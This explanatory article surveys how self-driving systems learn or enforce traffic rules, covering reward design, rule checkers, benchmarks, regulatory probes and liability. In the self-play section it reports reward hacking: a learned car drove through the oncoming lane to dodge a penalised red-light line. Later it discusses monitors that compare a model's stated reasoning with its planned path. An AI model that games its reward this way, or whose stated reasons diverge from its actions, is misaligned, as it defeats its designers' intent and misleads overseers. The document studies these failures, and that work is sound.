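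With weights that put safety first, the model averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. The comparison is biased in the model's favor, because the simulated cars didn't have to work out where everyone was from camera images, and every other driver was an equally careful copy of the model.

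The team also had to deal with discounting, the usual practice in reinforcement learning of counting later rewards for less than immediate ones. Suppose every step of 0.3 seconds takes 0.5% off the value of everything that follows. A ten-second wait at a red light then takes 15% off the car's future reward, and a one-minute wait takes off 63%. If the penalty for running the light is 50% of that reward, the car waits at the short light and runs the long one.

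Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to ten seconds during training so that a driver penalised heavily for running them would never gain by doing so. They found that the trained model also waited at the much longer lights it sometimes met in tests. People chose the penalty, the value of reaching a goal and the length of the lights, and together these produced the rule "stop at a red light", although nobody wrote it as an instruction. People therefore still specify the rule by hand, but through the reward, where it is harder to read than in the Highway Code.

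The paper is inconsistent about stop signs. Its main text includes a penalty for running them, but the detailed reward in the appendix penalises only crossing a stop line at a red light.

### Finding a way round the red light

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, noticed this conflict when they built a similar system at the University of Tartu. They hope to use it in a real car in the city, so they trained on a detailed map with 436 km of Tartu's lanes. They also varied the weights between drivers. At the highest weights, the main rewards and penalties were:

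| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 |
| Hitting another vehicle at 10 m/s | −2 |
| Hitting the edge of the road at 10 m/s | −2 |
| Crossing a traffic-light line on red | −1 |
| Braking, accelerating or cornering too hard | −0.01 per tenth of a second |
| Crossing a stop or give-way line | 0 |

By these numbers, a collision at 10 m/s is as bad as running two red lights. The value in the last row is zero because the map doesn't distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, and the team didn't want cars to stop at every give-way sign.

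The cars learned some lawful habits anyway. In 128 tests that required a car to change lanes before turning, it turned from the wrong lane only once. The cars also learned to avoid each other, but not who has priority. The researchers staged 63 meetings between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. None ended in a collision, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the stop lines from the model changed the outcome in only one case.

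The model was similarly unreliable at crossings. It stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting to cross and drove in front of 15% of those already walking. It received no reward for giving way to them.

The reward had a gap in its treatment of traffic lights. The team tested the model in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and inspected 110 red-light violations. About 84% occurred because CARLA defines a violation differently and penalises cars that have crossed the line but not yet fully entered the junction when the light turns red. In the other 16%, the car drove round the light. The reward penalised only crossing a line that spanned the lane entering the junction, so the car moved into the oncoming lane, went round the line and lost no points. Researchers call this reward hacking. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, which can include exploiting loopholes that nobody noticed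 in the formula.

Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red. They don't have a similar fix for stop lines, because they haven't found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded. Motional and Kontrol had the same difficulty with Nevada's yielding rule. Developers who use reinforcement learning can avoid writing an instruction to yield, but they still have to define yielding if they want to reward it.

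Self-play can produce better results than the Tartu models did. On CARLA's standard test routes, the Tartu model that was better at completing routes had a red-light violation rate of 2.20, compared with 0.01 for the Apple model. The Apple model is about ten times larger and was trained on far more driving. Sisask and colleagues believe its red-light penalty was very similar to theirs, so they can't fully explain the difference.

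### What learning can do that a rule-writer can't

The strongest reason to learn from data is that people can drive well without being able to say how. To write down the "safe gap" in Rule 171, an engineer would have to choose a number for each combination of oncoming speed, rain, view and acceleration. A model trained on recordings can learn from thousands of gaps that drivers took or refused, without anyone defining the phrase. It can also learn customs this way, such as edging forward to show that you want to go next.

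Self-play has also produced behaviour that nobody programmed. The Apple model learned to take turns where two lanes merge, to make multi-point turns when a crash blocked the road, and to choose another route when an obstruction appeared 156 m ahead. In one test, it briefly entered the oncoming lane to escape a car accelerating towards it from behind, a danger that RSS doesn't cover.

Training can also handle exceptions that nobody has listed. Talamini and colleagues point out that a penalty discourages an action but doesn't forbid it, so a car can learn to overtake where the rules discourage it if that is the only way to avoid a crash. With written rules, someone must think of that exception beforehand, or at least rank the collision rule above the overtaking rule.

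These advantages depend on whether the car learns from human recordings or self-play. Human recordings contain useful customs, but also rolling stops and badly judged gaps. Self-play produces customs that suit copies of the same model but may confuse people. For example, cars in Tartu's simulation can avoid collisions if those on the main road usually give way to those on the side road, but a human driver behind a main-road car won't expect it to stop. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main challenges for self-play, and adds a reward for driving as a model of human drivers would. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) also combines self-play with recordings of people. This seems a sensible compromise, since the recordings can teach the car human customs and the simulated crashes can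 teach it what to avoid.

### Inspecting and proving a learned rule

A person can learn when Sartor and Wyner's car must stop by reading four lines of Logical English. The Apple system, by contrast, has about six million weights, half for choosing actions and half for estimating future reward, and no particular group of them contains the rule for red lights.

Researchers can still experiment on a model. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues removed vehicles from a scene one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the model's choice. The Tartu team ran a similar test by hiding stop lines, which gave evidence that the model was ignoring a sign it could detect. But such tests cover only the scenes that researchers try, so they can't produce a full list of the conditions under which the car will stop.

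Another concern is how learned models drive on roads unlike those in their training data. On CARLA's roads, the Tartu models sometimes stopped midway through a tight turn despite having room to finish it, and the researchers suspect that Tartu has few such turns. The Apple model performed better on unfamiliar maps, including real ones from several cities, after training on its distorted artificial maps. More varied training evidently helps, but a company can't be sure how much variety is enough.

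Proving that a car obeys the rules is harder still. Without a proof like the one for RSS, a company usually has to rely on statistics. If a car meets n red lights and runs none of them, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of violations is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that the car runs fewer than 1 in 100,000, the car would have to stop at about 300,000 red lights in a row. A simulator can supply that many lights quickly, but then the result depends on how closely the simulated junctions resemble real ones.

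### Planners compared

Researchers usually compare planners on nuPlan, a benchmark with recorded traffic from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The planner receives accurate information about the scene, drives a simulated car for several seconds, and gets a score from 0 to 100. In the "reactive" version, the other cars respond to the simulated car.

In 2023, Daniel Dauner and colleagues surprised many researchers with PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that beat the learned planners of the time. It generates several ways of following the centre of the lane at different speeds, simulates each one briefly and picks the best. Look points out that PDM-Closed makes this choice with a formula very similar to the benchmark's own score, which gives it an advantage on that benchmark.

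Learned planners have since improved. The table shows reactive scores on a standard set of scenarios, Val14, and a harder set, Test14-hard. Most of the scores come from Look's comparison, but Gigaflow's comes from its own paper.

| Planner | How it chooses a path | Val14 | Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Written rules | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| Look's best on nuPlan | Written rules | 90.4 | 79.3 |
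| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.8 | 69.2 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 90.6 | – |
| Gigaflow | Self-play | 93.8 | – |
| PLUTO | Imitation plus rules | 89.7 | 76.9 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Imitation plus rules | 92.9 | 82.0 |

Imitation alone does worst here. Adding a rule-based refinement step to Diffusion Planner raises its scores by 10 and 13 points. *Mosaic* (2026) found the same pattern across other planners and reported that its own combination of learned and rule-based planners had outperformed Gigaflow. Purely rule-based planners have improved too. *RAD-LAD* (2026) presents one that significantly outperforms PDM-Closed, and observes that planners trained only by imitation often do poorly at staying within safety limits. Self-play can match or beat rule-based planners on the standard set, so the 2023 result no longer shows that rules beat learning in general.

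The results don't clearly show that learning does better in unusual situations, where it should have an advantage. On interPlan, a benchmark that concentrates on such situations, *FlowDrive* lists scores of 24.7 for Diffusion Planner, 41.2 for the rule-based PDM-Closed and 42.9 for PLUTO. All three scores are poor, and Diffusion Planner, which relies purely on imitation, has the lowest.

However, nuPlan may make rule-based planners look better than they are. Its reactive cars follow a simple formula for keeping their distance, and PDM-Closed uses the same formula to generate its own plans. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced these cars with more realistic ones, and scores fell for rule-based planners and for a hybrid that relies on rules.

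These scores are also a surprisingly poor measure of whether a planner obeys the law. nuPlan deducts points for speeding, driving in the wrong direction and leaving the road, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that it does not deduct points for running red lights. Because it also rewards progress and penalises hard braking, a planner can improve its score by running a red light. In CARLA, the penalty for running a red light is nearly as large as the penalty for hitting a vehicle. On CARLA's standard routes, the Apple model had a violation rate of 0.01 for red lights and 0.00 for stop signs, so a learned driver can obey both rules very consistently in simulation.

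Look's November 2026 experiment tested planners with imperfect perception by keeping UniAD's learned perception and replacing its learned planner with sixteen textbook ones in turn. The test used 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator that generates realistic camera images. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine of the sixteen replacements scored higher, and the best scored 41.8. In 80 scenarios with a stationary car in the way, UniAD's planner hit the car 31 times and the best textbook planner hit it 13 times. When another car steered directly at them, the best textbook planner had no advantage because it relied on forecasts that didn't include the swerve.

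In 31 of the 182 runs where UniAD hit a car, the textbook planner finished the route with the same perception. This is good evidence that some of UniAD's crashes come from its planner. It is weaker evidence against learned planners in general, because UniAD dates from 2023 and a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. HUGSIM also doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane. The textbook planners weren't entirely hand-made either, since Look used recorded drives to tune the weights in their formulas.

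### Red lights on real roads

Evidence from public roads is less clear. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into traffic violations by Tesla's FSD software, including driving through red lights. The inquiry covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles (NHTSA, 2025).

The agency's investigation started with 58 incidents, some involving cars driving in the wrong direction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025). The incidents included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a Xinhua report reprinted in Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle, and four of those six crashes caused injuries. Some owners also complained that FSD failed to recognise traffic lights or to stop completely at red.

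By December 2025 the count had risen to 80, made up of 62 complaints from drivers, 14 reports from Tesla and four media accounts, according to EVMagz, a website about electric cars. Some of the original violations happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. In March 2026, NHTSA was still collecting evidence and extended Tesla's deadline to 13 April for a question that involved a large volume of data (NHTSA, 2026). The inquiry was a preliminary evaluation, the stage before an engineering analysis.

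Captive International's *Red light for Tesla as US regulators start autonomous vehicle investigation* (2025) notes that a human supervises FSD, which Tesla classes as Level 2, or partial automation. This makes the 80 reports hard to interpret, because supervisors probably prevented some violations by braking in time, and many drivers who saw a violation may not have complained. The reports also don't include how many red lights FSD stopped at correctly, so we can't use them to calculate a violation rate or tell whether FSD breaks the law more often than people do.

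They show that a learned driver can run red lights on public roads, but not why. FSD might have failed to detect the light, linked it to the wrong lane, or detected it correctly and still driven through. Unlike the rolling-stop function, an end-to-end system has no written conditions for investigators to read, so they have to infer the cause from recordings of what the car did.

In a newer case, NHTSA received a petition in September 2026 alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, which have no human supervisor at the wheel, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. In October, it began evaluating whether to investigate (NHTSA, 2026). The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and is based on three videos, with no reported crashes. Engineers can easily write down a school-zone limit, but the car also has to determine whether the zone is active at that moment.

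## Combining written rules with a learned driver

If a learned driver speeds past schools, the company can add the speed limit as a written rule without replacing the driver with a rule base. For example, it can include the limit in the training score or check every path the driver proposes against it.

Sartor and colleagues did not combine written rules with a learned driver in *Mind the Gaps*, which they presented in October 2024, and said only that they might consider doing so in future. By December 2025, Sartor and Wyner had narrowed the logic's role to checking what a learned model proposes. They noted that the results of these checks could also help train a learned driver, but preferred to have the car apply the rules on the road.

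With a learned driver, the query hardly changes. At a red light, the system still checks whether "ego can enter the junction", and the answer should still be no. But a learned model, which Sartor and Wyner didn't build, now has to propose the action. Such a model typically produces a path rather than a phrase like "enter the junction", so developers must write code that recognises when a path enters a junction. They must also decide what the car does when the answer is no.

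Engineers can join rules and learning in at least seven places:

| Where they meet | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Learned perception with written decisions | Sensor data | Facts, which written rules use to choose a manoeuvre |
| Rules induced from examples | Scenes labelled by experts | Readable rules |
| Checker | Proposed paths and facts about the scene | Accepted, rejected or corrected paths |
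| Fallback | A rejected path or a warning | A replacement path |
| Training | Driving scored by written rules | A learned driver with no written rules on board |
| Learned scores in a rulebook | A path and its scene | A violation score for the written ranking |
| Legal retrieval | A description of the scene | The laws that apply and the duties they create |

### Readable rules from labelled scenes

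The simplest arrangement uses learning only for perception, and written rules decide what the car does. Those rules can come from labelled examples instead of a legal text. Bouchard, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2024), in *A Rule-Based Behaviour Planner for Autonomous Driving*, induced their rules from 683 traffic scenes that experts had labelled with the correct behaviour. Their algorithm starts with an overly general rule, such as "always drive at the speed limit". It finds a scene where the rules give the wrong answer, adds a condition to one of the rules, and repeats until they match every label.

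The result was 330 rules for choosing a manoeuvre and 16 for details such as where to stop. In one of the paper's examples, a car approaches a stop line at 35 km/h while a pedestrian is on the crossing. Three rules apply: drive at the limit of 50 km/h, halt at the end of the lane, and halt at the stop line. The software selects halting because it is the most cautious manoeuvre, then uses the second set of rules to select the stop line as the place to halt.

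The researchers tested the rules in a University of Waterloo car on 110 km of public roads, with a safety driver on board. The rule engine could make up to 300 decisions a second, while the other components typically ran 10 times a second. The safety driver intervened 58 times, or about once every 1.9 km. Bouchard and colleagues put this at about 98% autonomy, similar to a well-known end-to-end system from 2016, though they admit the comparison isn't rigorous. The percentage also makes the driving sound better than it was, because the formula, taken from the 2016 work, counts each intervention as six seconds of lost autonomy, only about 2% of the average five and a half minutes between interventions.

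About 64% of the interventions happened in situations the car wasn't built for, mostly involving things it couldn't detect, such as animals, bicycles and heavy vehicles. In the other 36%, the car was too cautious. It got stuck at some intersections because its tracking software couldn't tell whether another vehicle was parked or creeping forward. A creeping vehicle might have had priority, so the car waited, and its rules, though sensible individually, together gave it no way to stop waiting.

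When this car makes a mistake, engineers can find the responsible rule and the labelled scenes it was learned from, add a new scene and run the algorithm again. That is much harder with a learned driver. However, the rules are guaranteed to match only the labelled scenes. Experts also remove details they consider irrelevant before adding a scene, so the car may repeat its mistake even in the situation that prompted the update.

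### A red light and a checker

With a checker, the learned driver finds a path and written rules can veto it. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) added a checker to Drive-JEPA, an end-to-end planner, without changing the planner itself. Drive-JEPA proposes and scores 32 paths for the next four seconds. A separate vision-language model uses images from three cameras to write a fact sheet, which includes the colour of the traffic light and the distance to the stop line. The checker then uses these facts to test each path against five written clauses.

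Suppose a car is approaching a red light at 30 mph, or 13.4 m/s, and is 40 m from the line. To keep the example short, the planner proposes only three paths:

1. The planner's favourite path continues at the same speed and covers 54 m in four seconds. The next brakes at 1 m/s² and covers 46 m, and the last brakes at 2.5 m/s² and covers 34 m.
2. The vision-language model reports a red light with a stop line 40 m ahead.
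3. The red-light clause requires a path to stay behind the line. The checker removes the first two paths, which cross it by 14 m and 6 m.
4. The car follows the third path. It is still moving at 3.4 m/s after four seconds, but if it keeps braking it stops about 4 m before the line.

Afterwards, an investigator can see that the checker removed the planner's favourite path because of a red light.

On real images, the model missed about a third of the red lights. If it misses this one, the red-light clause has no effect, and the car may take its top-ranked path through the junction. About a quarter of the red lights the model reported on real images were false, which could make the car stop for no reason.

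The clause itself is also weak because, as printed, it tests where the path goes but not whether the car could still stop afterwards. For example, a path that ends 1 m before the line at 20 mph passes. A stricter clause would also require the remaining distance to the line to be at least `v²/(2b)`, where v is the car's speed at the end of the path and b is its braking deceleration.

In tests on a difficult benchmark, the checker raised the planner's score from 41.2 to 43.6 out of 100. Jain and colleagues then ran a control that changed the planner's choice at the same moments but took its next-best path without consulting any facts. The checker beat this control by 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 4.2, so the facts may have contributed nothing. When the checker used exact facts from maps and annotations, the margin was 3.6 points and clearly above zero.

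The checker gives investigators a reason for every intervention, but the reason is often wrong. It changed the path in 1,221 test frames, and the simulator confirmed the stated reason in only 40% of them.

A checker can also correct a path instead of rejecting it. *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023) adds a separate legal module after a motion planner that accounts only for collisions. When the module predicts a violation, such as following too closely, it looks up a predefined way to return to lawful driving and recalculates the path. If the car is breaking several laws at once, a priority order sets which one the module handles first.

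In simulations based on recorded Chinese motorway traffic, the module raised compliance from 13.85% to 84.46%. It eliminated what the researchers call active violations, so the remaining violations were presumably caused by other drivers, for example by cutting in. The starting figure was low partly because the planner ignored traffic law. Because the module is separate, engineers could also put it after a learned driver.

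Written limits in such a module also need checking. Ma and colleagues list 15 m/s as the speed difference required for overtaking. To pass a lorry travelling at 80 km/h, a car would then have to travel at 134 km/h, above the Chinese motorway limit of 120 km/h. They may have meant 15 km/h.

### When the checker rejects every path

In Jain and colleagues' system, if all 32 paths the planner proposes break a clause, the car follows the planner's original choice, so the checker has no effect.

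Braking isn't always the better alternative. Suppose the car detects the red light only 10 m before the line. At 30 mph it would have to brake at about 9 m/s² to stop, which is close to the limit on a dry road, so every realistic path crosses the line. If the light has only just turned red, driving on may be safer than stopping in the middle of the junction. If it has been red for 20 seconds, cross traffic is probably moving and the car should brake as hard as it can. The checker would need the time since the light turned red, which Jain and colleagues' fact sheet doesn't include.

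Researchers at UCLA and three other universities measured the cost of rejecting paths in *AutoAgent0* (2026). They added a checker and other components to SparseDriveV2, an end-to-end driver, and tested it in CARLA on a set of routes that includes many unusual situations:

| System | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With a checker and a cautious fallback | 60.0% | 0.095 |
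| With better scene data as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery planning as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The full system with perfect scene data | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The checker alone prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes successfully because it often had no good alternative to the path the checker had rejected. Recovery planning supplies alternatives by having a vision-language model choose from a small library of manoeuvres, such as creeping forward, passing an obstacle or reversing. The checker tests the resulting path, and if it rejects that path, the model receives the reason and tries again.

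Having more manoeuvres didn't by itself raise the success rate, which was 73.0% when the software chose them at random and 74.0% with the cautious fallback. Recovery planning nearly tripled collisions compared with the fallback, because driving round an obstacle is riskier than staying behind it. The model takes seconds to respond, so this method suits a car that has already slowed down or stopped.

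The team also tried six other safety layers around the same driver, and all reduced the number of successful routes. One braked whenever the car broke the safe distances in RSS, Mobileye's formula. With that layer, the share of successful routes fell from 63.8% to 55.6%, although the overall driving score rose slightly. The researchers adapted these layers themselves and ran each route only once, so the comparison may favour their system. Still, it suggests that a layer that can only slow the car may leave it stuck.

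A rule-based fallback has worked in a real car, at least as a demonstration. In *SafetyNet* (2021), Vitelli, Chang and colleagues trained a planner on 300 hours of expert driving and added a layer of written rules that checked its decisions. The system took full control of a car in downtown San Francisco. The rules covered basics such as avoiding collisions and choosing a physically possible path, which are much easier to write than a whole traffic code. Liu and colleagues applied the idea to traffic law by adding a rule-based backup to a driver trained with reinforcement learning, according to Ma and colleagues' review.

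A driverless car's fallback needs as much testing as its learned driver. The fallback takes over in the hardest moments, and it may start from a position its designers didn't expect.

### When the checker uses the same perception

A learned driver can run a red light because it missed the light or because it detected the light but chose badly. A rule checker that relies on the driver's own perception can catch only the second kind of mistake.

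Suppose a driver without a checker would run 100 red lights, 60 because it failed to detect the light and 40 despite detecting it. A checker with the same perception can prevent at most 40 of these violations. A checker with separate perception that detects 65% of red lights, as Jain and colleagues' model did on real images, would prevent about 65 if its misses were unrelated to the driver's. A checker using both would prevent about 79, because the separate perception would detect 39 of the 60 lights the driver missed. In practice the number would be lower, since glare or a lorry can hide a light from both perception systems.

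In the *AutoAgent0* experiments, the checker alone reduced the success rate, and better scene data then raised it by 14 percentage points. Part of the full system's benefit may come from an extra sensor, because SparseDriveV2 uses only cameras, while the added detection system also uses lidar. With BridgeDrive, a driver that already had lidar, the system raised success by only 5.3 points, from 85.0% to 90.3%, although BridgeDrive also had less room to improve.

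Separate perception is more expensive, needs more computing power, and produces more false alarms. It also doesn't help with anything the checker can't describe, because, as Jain and colleagues point out, a hazard with no entry on the fact sheet can't affect the choice of path. A fallen power cable, for example, might influence a learned driver's camera-based decision even if the checker had no category for it.

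Some monitors don't use traffic rules. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes one for models that write out their reasoning as they drive. It tests whether the planned path matches the manoeuvre the model described, so it could catch a model that writes "stop at the red light" and then plans to drive on. But if the model misses the light, its reasoning and path will match, and the monitor won't flag the error.

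### Rules in training and learned scores in a rulebook

Engineers can also use the rules before release, while the driver is still learning. Ma and colleagues' review describes an alternative to fixed penalties in the reward, which treats the law as a constraint. Engineers set the highest violation rate they will accept, and training adjusts the weight, written λ:

`maximise: reward − λ × (violation rate − permitted rate)`

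If the permitted rate is 1 in 1,000 red lights and the car runs 5, λ rises and so does the penalty for each violation. Once the car is below the limit, λ can fall again. Engineers therefore don't have to guess the right weight. But the constraint applies to an average, so a car could meet it by stopping at 999 ordinary lights and running the same badly placed one every time. After training, the car also has no written rule on board to stop it from running a light.

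Using rules in training can still work better than checking them on the road. Jain and colleagues trained a second model, a path scorer, to predict how a simulator would grade each path for collisions, traffic lights, driving direction and other criteria. The simulator has exact information about the scene, while the scorer uses only what the planner extracts from its camera. The scorer raised the planner's benchmark score from 41.2 to 50.7, a gain about four times as large as the checker's. The share of simulated follow-up situations in which the planner failed a basic test, such as avoiding a collision, fell from 28.6% to 18.0%. But the scorer's output doesn't show why it ranked one path above another, whereas the checker gives a reason, though sometimes a wrong one.

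A rulebook ranks rules and gives each path a violation score for every rule. Some of these scores could be learned from data. For example, a Chinese regulation forbids "hindering" other drivers but doesn't define the word. A company could ask people to rate how much recorded manoeuvres hinder other drivers, train a model to predict their ratings, and use its predictions as the violation scores for that rule. Only the scores would be learned, and people could still read the written ranking.

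Small errors in a learned score can have large effects, however, because the ranking is strict. Suppose "don't hinder others" ranks above "avoid delay", and the model scores two harmless paths at 0.02 and 0.01 for hindrance. The car must take the second path even if that means a ten-minute wait. A tolerance that treats any score below, say, 0.1 as zero would fix this case.

The planner may also choose a path because the model has underestimated how much that path violates the rules, and this becomes more likely as the planner compares more paths. Jain and colleagues' scorer chooses among 288 paths, 256 of them from a fixed library. It selects a library path only if that path scores better than the planner's best path by a set margin, which should reduce the problem but can't remove it.

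### Retrieving the law for the scene

A language model can also find the relevant law for each scene. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and labelled each with the conditions under which it applies, using a list of 227 features such as "T-intersection" or a type of road marking. The software retrieves a provision when the scene has all of its labels, which is the same test that the Rules of the Road Advisor uses for the Highway Code. A language model then turns the retrieved text into a set of things the car must or must not do.

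Matching provisions to labels is the hard part. Without extra training, Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, found 95.6% of the correct labels, but only 19.3% of the labels it assigned were correct. For instance, it often assigned "intersection" to a provision that mentioned only traffic lights. After the researchers trained a short set of numerical prompts for each label, the model still found 95.3% of the correct labels, and 76.3% of the labels it assigned were correct.

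The final requirements scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly double the scores of the best alternative method. But this scale measures how many words the output shares with the correct answer. If the correct answer were "yield to vehicles from the right", the output "yield to vehicles from the left" would be dangerously wrong but still score 0.83, because five of its six words match. A newer language model would probably do better, but a company would still need to test whether the output has the correct legal meaning before letting it control a car.

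The model can run before a trip. Jian and colleagues attached the requirements to more than 1,500 km of mapped roads in nine robotaxi areas in the US and China, so people could review them in advance. This works for lane markings and permanent signs, but duties that depend on another vehicle's movements still have to be checked on the road.

They also installed the system as a real-time monitor in a national competition, where 20 automated driving systems drove cars on real roads among virtual traffic. More than half failed to yield properly to road users such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at crossings, and 85% made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings. However, the monitor received the virtual road users' movements directly, so the test shows only how well it applied the law with almost perfect information about traffic. The organisers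 had also designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so the percentages don't describe ordinary driving.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo uses a checker in its commercial service, but it is unclear how much of it consists of written rules. In December 2025, Waymo called it a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the paths its generative model produces. In August 2026, Waymo described it as a separate "AI-based safety system" that checks every path against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws". Waymo added that the checks use techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

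These descriptions suggest that people have stated at least some of the limits, and that learned software helps decide whether a path breaks them. A maximum braking force could easily be a line of code, while judging whether the car has yielded properly probably involves a trained model. Waymo doesn't say in either post which traffic laws are explicit rules, so it would be wrong to treat the layer as a rule base like Sartor and Wyner's.

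It is also unclear how independent the layer is from the learned driver. In the 2025 design, one shared model interprets the sensor data, generates paths and produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies mainly on those signals, it may miss the same red light as the driver. Waymo may have other safeguards, but neither post explains where the layer gets the rest of its information or what the car does when the layer rejects every path.

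### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Waymo uses the validation layer to distinguish itself from companies that rely on a single end-to-end model. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they "are not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". He argued that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that a car can't undo a mistake. Waymo has more driverless experience than its rivals, which makes the argument more credible. But it would benefit commercially if regulators adopted its standards, and it gave no figures for the systems it rejected.

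Tesla argues that written interfaces between the stages lose information and that many driving judgements are too subtle to code. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, said in 2025 that it is easier to learn human values from data than to write them down. His example was a car deciding whether to drive through a large puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. Wayve, a British company, emphasises that a single model trained on varied data should be able to drive in new cities and different vehicles without a detailed map or new rules for each. The missing entries on Jain and colleagues' fact sheet support Tesla's point about interfaces, because a checker can't act on facts that its list leaves out.

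Mobileye uses learned components but keeps its written safety rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), as an explicit limit on what the planner may do. It has also described a design in which a guardian checks whether the primary system's plan is valid, and a fallback system drives if it isn't. This design should fail only if at least two of the three parts are wrong at once. If each part failed independently once in 1,000 decisions, two or more would fail together about three times in a million decisions, though shared perception errors would make this more frequent.

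Mobileye also argues that end-to-end developers still write rules in effect, because they have to decide which recorded driving to keep. That seems correct, so the phrase "no hand-written rules" is less informative than it sounds.

Nvidia has developed Alpamayo-R1, a model that produces a path together with written reasoning. In its software for car makers, Nvidia runs a conventional driving system alongside an end-to-end one. Having a second system matters because written reasoning isn't a reliable safeguard. Jain and colleagues cite work by Feng and colleagues in which small changes to an image altered Alpamayo-R1's actions, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while its stated reasons stayed the same.

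The companies' designs are more alike than their slogans suggest. Waymo also trains its model end to end, in the sense that training can use errors in the final path to adjust every earlier stage. It adds readable intermediate results, such as objects and road layouts, and a separate component that can veto a path. The companies therefore disagree mainly about whether the veto's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

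The research gives some support to both approaches. The full *AutoAgent0* system improved every driver it was added to, but it helped the weakest most. UniAD's success rate rose from 32.0% to 69.0%, while BridgeDrive's barely changed on familiar kinds of routes, from 95.0% to 95.3%. On unfamiliar kinds, BridgeDrive's rate rose from 75.0% to 85.3%.

Jain and colleagues found a clearer drawback when they added a simplified check to their improved planner that limited how far it could travel before the next required stop. The check gained 3.7 points in scenes where the original planner failed a basic safety test and lost 2.1 points in the others. At those rates, it would help overall only if the original planner failed in more than about 36% of scenes, and on ordinary driving data that planner failed in about 3%.

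That calculation treats a lost point as equally bad wherever it occurs. A passenger would accept many slightly slow journeys to avoid one serious crash, so a checker can be worth including in a driverless car even if it lowers the car's average score. To judge Waymo's checker, outsiders would need to know how often it rejects a path, how often the rejection is right, and how many dangerous paths it lets through.

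## Enforcing and changing the rules after release

In the autumn of 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, repeatedly recorded Waymo cars driving past while children were getting on or off. A human driver could get a ticket for this and might behave better next time, but a driverless car has no driver to punish, and the same software runs in thousands of other cars. The law has to specify who is responsible for the violation, and the company has to correct the software without introducing other errors.

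### Who is liable when there is no driver

When a human driver injures somebody, the victim usually claims negligence. According to Sartor and colleagues, the victim must show an injury or damage, a duty of care owed by the driver, a breach of that duty, and a causal link between the breach and the harm. Under an English judgment of 1856, people are negligent if they do something a reasonable person wouldn't, or fail to do something a reasonable person would. Drivers owe this duty to pedestrians and others nearby, and the junction rules in the Highway Code partly describe how to meet it.

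Negligence is hard to apply to software because carelessness and inattention are states of a human mind. Product liability avoids that problem because the victim has to show that a defect in the product caused the harm. For driving software, the most relevant kind of defect is an unreasonably unsafe design. Depending on the test, courts compare the design with the state of the art, look for a safer alternative, or ask what users could reasonably expect.

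Suppose a driverless car pulls away from a stop sign and hits a cyclist. Most people can say what a careful driver would have done at that junction, but to show that the software's design was defective, the victim may need experts to explain what a better detector would have done and whether it would have caused more false alarms elsewhere.

Sartor and his co-authors try to bring the approaches together through the principle that a car should be at least as safe as the driver it replaces. On this view, manufacturers or programmers are liable if the car performs worse than a human taking due care in the same conditions, or if a defective product contributes to an accident. The user can be liable only if the car has left its operational design domain or the user has asked it to hand back control.

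This standard is fair to victims, but someone has to decide whether it applies to a single manoeuvre or to the fleet's whole record. A fleet could have half as many crashes per mile as careful human drivers and still pass school buses that any careful driver would stop for. A human driver can't escape liability for hitting a child by pointing to thirty years without an accident, and giving a company that defence would be odd.

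The standard of a careful human driver can also be too low. If lidar detects a pedestrian in dark clothes at 70 m and a careful human would see the same person only at 30 m, the car should use the extra distance, but a company could meet the human standard without doing so. Product liability's test for a safer alternative design would catch this failure, which is a good reason to keep product liability alongside the comparison with a human.

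Some countries let victims get compensation without first settling these questions. In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. In Germany, a vehicle's keeper is generally liable for injuries even without fault. A robotaxi's keeper is normally the company that operates it.

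Software updates also affect liability. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product and a maker can be liable for defects that its updates introduce. In US federal courts, victims generally can't use a later repair to prove that the original design was defective, because allowing this might discourage repairs. They may be able to use it if the company denies that a safer design was feasible.

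### Traffic law for driverless fleets in late 2026

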